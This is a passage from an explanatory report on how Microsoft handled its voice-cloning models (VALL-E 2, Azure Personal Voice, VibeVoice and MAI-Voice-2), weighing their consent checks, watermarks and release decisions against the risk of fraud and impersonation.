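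Nothing suggests that banks, phone companies or detector developers used the summer of 2024 to prepare for open models as good as VALL-E 2. Microsoft hadn't announced a delay, so they had no date to prepare for. The high error rates in RVCBench suggest that detection is still far behind voice cloning, although at least three of the nine detectors tested date from 2021 or 2022.

Another reply to the sceptic is that a release can do harm by making a known capability easier to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that skilled people could generate realistic fake photographs of faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it. The Biden robocall fits this pattern because its maker used a simple commercial product. But the photograph example shows only that access spreads, not how much harm follows, and it applies better to a polished Microsoft product than to research code. Microsoft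 could also have put voice cloning in front of millions of people who would never look for it, but nobody has measured how many of them would misuse it, and the company could have attached conditions.

The publicity itself may have had effects. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that attention to a dangerous capability can give malicious people ideas, and headlines about a voice generator "too dangerous to release" draw such attention. They add that public concern can also push companies to build defences. There is no evidence on which effect was larger for VALL-E 2.

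Microsoft's restraint might have encouraged other developers to be careful, but Ovadya and Whittlestone note that if some researchers agree to hold back, others can gain an advantage by ignoring the agreement. There is little evidence that Microsoft's example spread, since Alibaba and the teams behind MaskGCT and F5-TTS all published their weights within six months of the decision. The ethics statement in *F5-TTS* calls the work "purely a research project", as Microsoft's does, and names the same risk of "spoofing voice identification". *F5-TTS* describes watermarks and a detector as imperative, but also promises to release the model.

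## What happened when Microsoft did offer voice cloning

Microsoft was already selling zero-shot voice cloning when its researchers said they had no plans to release VALL-E 2. The product, Azure Personal Voice, became generally available on 21 May 2024, a few weeks before the VALL-E 2 paper. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use it, and the company requires the same for its newer commercial models. In August 2025, however, Microsoft Research let anyone download another voice cloner, VibeVoice, but withdrew much of the release within 11 days.

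### Personal Voice and its controls

Microsoft opened a preview of Personal Voice on 15 November 2023. Qinying Liao (2023) explained in *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* that the service needs a minute of a person's speech, copies the voice in seconds and can use it to speak about 100 languages. Its customers are businesses that build the feature into their own apps. Microsoft also sells a "professional voice" for brands and characters, which requires 300 to 2,000 recorded utterances and 20 to 40 hours of computing.

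A business first has to apply and describe its intended use. During the preview, Microsoft accepted two kinds of use. A customer could put cloned voices in an app, such as a voice assistant or a game, if the app didn't read out open-ended or user-written text and didn't let anyone share the audio. A customer could also dub films and other entertainment, if it kept sole control of the voices and the results. Anyone with another use in mind had to write to Microsoft.

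These limits may prevent more fraud than the other controls, because a scammer needs to choose the words and use the audio elsewhere. They also exclude some people whom voice cloning could help. An app that speaks whatever a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis types fit neither category, because the text is open-ended. Yet Chen and colleagues named such patients as possible users of VALL-E 2.

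The person whose voice the customer wants to copy must then record a statement acknowledging that the customer will create and use a copy. Azure builds the voice profile from this statement and the voice prompt. This check is stricter than relying on the user's own assurance, the main safeguard at four of the services Consumer Reports assessed. A fraudster who has only a stranger's podcast doesn't have the statement. He might be able to fake it with another voice cloner, though, and Microsoft doesn't explain in its overview of the service how it would detect the fake.

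Customers also have to accept a code of conduct. It requires the speaker's explicit consent and disclosure that the speech is synthetic, and it forbids impersonation and deception. Breaking the code gives Microsoft grounds to end the contract.

Finally, Azure adds a watermark to the audio. According to Liao, it reveals whether Azure produced the speech and which voice the customer used. Bohan Li (2025) reported in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* that Microsoft's detector was more than 99.7 percent accurate on average across "various audio editing scenarios".

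The detector could have averaged 99.7 percent and still done much worse on one kind of editing. If Microsoft had tested 20 kinds and the detector had made no mistakes on 19, it could have been right only 94 percent of the time on the last. Li doesn't list the edits, so it is unclear whether they included sending the audio over a phone line or re-recording it from a loudspeaker, as a scam call would involve. Li also doesn't separate missed watermarks from false alarms. If the detector gave false alarms on 0.3 percent of genuine calls, a bank that received a million such calls a year would wrongly flag 3,000 of them.

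Nobody seems to have independently tested the consent check or the watermark, and Consumer Reports didn't include Microsoft in its assessment. There is no well-known case of either one failing, but this is only weak evidence that they work, since few outsiders can use the service and someone who receives a fake call rarely learns which software produced the voice.

The VALL-E 2 statement included two safeguards, a protocol for getting speakers' approval and a detector for synthetic speech. Personal Voice had the approval protocol, and its watermark partly served as a detector, but only for audio made with Azure.

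Microsoft already had a working consent procedure for Personal Voice when the VALL-E 2 paper came out, which makes it less likely that the company held the model back for lack of one. It could have offered VALL-E 2 to Personal Voice's approved customers under the same rules. Perhaps it saw no commercial need, because Personal Voice already had its own models.

### Whether Personal Voice was VALL-E under another name

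Microsoft hasn't said that Personal Voice was based on VALL-E. In *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice*, a post from 31 January 2024, Liao named "VALL-E (X)", FoundationTTS and NaturalSpeech 2 as examples of Microsoft's research on this type of model. Liao then introduced two upgraded models for customers, Dragon for expressive speech and Phoenix for fast responses, but didn't say which research either one was based on.

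The product team clearly knew about VALL-E and may have borrowed from it, but the post shows only that Microsoft was selling the same basic ability, zero-shot voice cloning. No published test seems to compare Dragon with VALL-E 2, so outsiders can't tell whether VALL-E 2 was better.

### Better models on the same terms

Microsoft announced a new version, DragonV2.1, in July 2025. It works from voice prompts of 5 to 90 seconds and averaged 12.8 percent fewer word errors than the first Dragon model across all supported languages and regional variants. In Microsoft's own listening test in English, it scored slightly higher than models from two unnamed competitors. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* warned that more natural speech increased the risk of malicious use. Customers still had to apply for access and obtain the speaker's consent.

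Microsoft's next major release was MAI-Voice-2, on 2 June 2026, which clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a comparison with real recordings in 11 languages. Listeners preferred the synthetic speech in 45.5 percent of 2,222 responses and the real recording in 44 percent, and the rest were ties. The gap of about 33 responses could easily be chance, so the synthetic speech did about as well as the real recordings.

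Chen and colleagues had claimed that VALL-E 2 reached roughly this quality on an easier test. Two years later, Microsoft was selling speech of this quality for $22 per million characters of text. If the company ever thought such speech was too dangerous to offer at all, it had changed its mind by then.

Microsoft kept the controls, however. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), customers who want to clone a voice must pass the Limited Access review and upload a recorded consent statement, as they had to for MAI-Voice-1. The listed uses also include voices for people with speech impairments, which the 2023 preview rules had left out.

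Microsoft AI says in the launch post that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible". That claim is too strong, because an approved customer could still lie or submit a forged statement, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the check. MAI-Voice-2.1 followed on 1 October 2026, as Li Dan reported in *微软上新三款语音AI模型* (2026), again with consent safeguards for cloning.

### The release of VibeVoice

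Microsoft Research took a different approach with VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model for long conversations such as podcasts. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. The user supplies a script and a voice prompt for each speaker. Furu Wei, a co-author of the VALL-E 2 paper, is the report's contact person.

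VibeVoice can handle such long recordings because it compresses sound heavily. VALL-E's EnCodec needs 600 codes per second of speech. VibeVoice uses 7.5 units per second, each a set of continuous values instead of a code from a table. Ninety minutes therefore take 40,500 units, which fit within the 65,536 the model can process at once. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, processes the script and voice prompts and tracks the conversation. A smaller network then turns its output into sound, starting each unit from random noise and refining it in ten steps.

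The developers trained versions of VibeVoice with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Twenty-four listeners rated eight long conversations from 1 to 5 for realism, richness and overall preference. The larger model averaged 3.76, ahead of 3.66 for a Google system and 3.40 for one from ElevenLabs. The test included no real recordings, so it doesn't show how close VibeVoice came to human speech.

For short clips, VibeVoice offered fraudsters little new. On a standard English test, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had a word error rate of 3.0 percent and a similarity score of 0.689. MaskGCT, which was already free to download, did better on both, with 2.6 percent and 0.714. Peng and colleagues give no short-clip results for the larger model, but in long conversations it matched the speakers' voices much better than the smaller one (0.692 against 0.548).

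The ethics text resembles the one for VALL-E 2. Peng and colleagues warn of impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and say the model is for research and development only. But this time Microsoft published the weights. *VibeVoice 1.5B*, Microsoft's description of the smaller model, lists as safeguards a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark and the logging of requests to detect abuse. Logging works for a demo on Microsoft's servers, but normally not for a copy on someone else's computer. A skilled user with the code can also try to remove the notice and the watermark.

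### Eleven days in public

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to its *VibeVoice* page (2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The larger model's weights followed a day later. On 4 September Microsoft deleted those weights and took down the GitHub page, according to the maintainer of a backup on the Python Package Index, PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025). The page returned the next day with the code replaced by a statement that Microsoft had "discovered instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

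Microsoft doesn't seem to have said what those uses were. The stated intent was research, so the phrase could cover anything from a fraudulent phone call to a company using VibeVoice for its podcast. A surviving copy of the larger model, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, comes with an equally broad list of forbidden uses. It includes cloning someone's voice without recorded consent, whether for ransom, for getting past a voice log-in, for advertising or for satire. This consent rule is much the same as Personal Voice's, but there is nobody to enforce it.

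Copies of the model remained available after the withdrawal. The PyPI maintainer had saved the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it and had also backed up the models. On 6 September, the maintainer announced unofficial code for training VibeVoice further. The copy on Hugging Face was still online in August 2026, with instructions for cloning a voice from a recording.

In April 2024, about two months before the VALL-E 2 paper, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a text model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it and put it back online, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*. People at the company therefore had a recent reason to know that they couldn't take back published weights.

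The withdrawal was also incomplete. In August 2026 the smaller model's weights were still available on Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face, in the files from the original upload. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation on GitCode, marks the larger model as "Disabled" and links to the smaller one. Microsoft hasn't explained why it treated the two models differently. It may have judged the smaller one less dangerous because it imitates voices less closely, or decided that deleting it was pointless once copies existed.

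Microsoft also changed its explanation of the withdrawal. In September 2025, it said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". A December version of the page, which another GitHub user copied, still included those words. By May 2026, Microsoft had replaced them with a statement that it had removed the code. The new wording left out Microsoft's only stated condition for bringing the code back, which it could hardly have met while copies were circulating.

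### A smaller model without free choice of voice

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that starts speaking after about 0.3 seconds. Anyone can download it, but the voices come "in an embedded format", meaning Microsoft has already converted the voice prompts into the numbers the model works with. Users can pick one of these voices but have no ready-made way to add their own from a recording, and must contact the team if they want another. Microsoft said it supplied the voices this way to reduce the risk of deepfakes and make the model respond faster.

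This is a compromise between withholding a model and publishing all of it. It wouldn't have worked for VALL-E 2 without changes, because that model takes voice prompts as EnCodec codes and EnCodec is free to download. Anyone with the weights could have converted a recording of any person into a prompt. A skilled developer may find a way to add new voices to VibeVoice-Realtime, but that takes more work than uploading a clip.

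| Model or service | Who can use it | Cloning from a recording | Can Microsoft cut off a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Voice, from 2023 | Approved businesses | With a recorded consent statement | Yes |
| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Anyone | Any recording | No |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, December 2025 | Anyone | Not offered | No |
| MAI-Voice-2, June 2026 | Approved customers, for cloning | With a recorded consent statement | Yes |

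### What the approval process bought, and what it cost

Microsoft keeps the Personal Voice model on its own servers, so it can refuse an applicant, close an account, or tighten the consent check for everyone at once if someone finds a way around it. With VibeVoice, it could only delete its own copy and ask people to behave responsibly. This difference supports keeping VALL-E 2's weights private, but not refusing to sell access to the model.

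The two cases also make it unlikely that Microsoft had a firm rule against open voice cloning. Fourteen months after the VALL-E 2 paper, a team that included one of its authors published a voice cloner with a similar warning. Either the company's view of the risk had changed, perhaps because good open tools had become common, or different teams made their own choices.

Microsoft gave no count of incidents or victims involving VibeVoice, and there doesn't seem to be an outside estimate either. A defender of open release could argue that Microsoft never showed that the model hurt anyone, and that the withdrawal was an overreaction if most of the unintended uses were harmless podcasts. But harm would be difficult to measure even if it were common, because Microsoft can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Evidence about the approval process is also lacking, as Microsoft doesn't appear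 to publish how many applicants it rejects or how much abuse it finds.

Open release also helped researchers such as the RVCBench team, which could include VibeVoice in its tests. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, chose the VibeVoice paper for a talk in 2026. Speech papers such as *ZipL-Dialog* (2026) and *CuteTTS* (2026) cite it, though this doesn't show that their developers ran the model. Outside researchers studying VALL-E 2 still depend on the scores and samples that Microsoft chose to publish.
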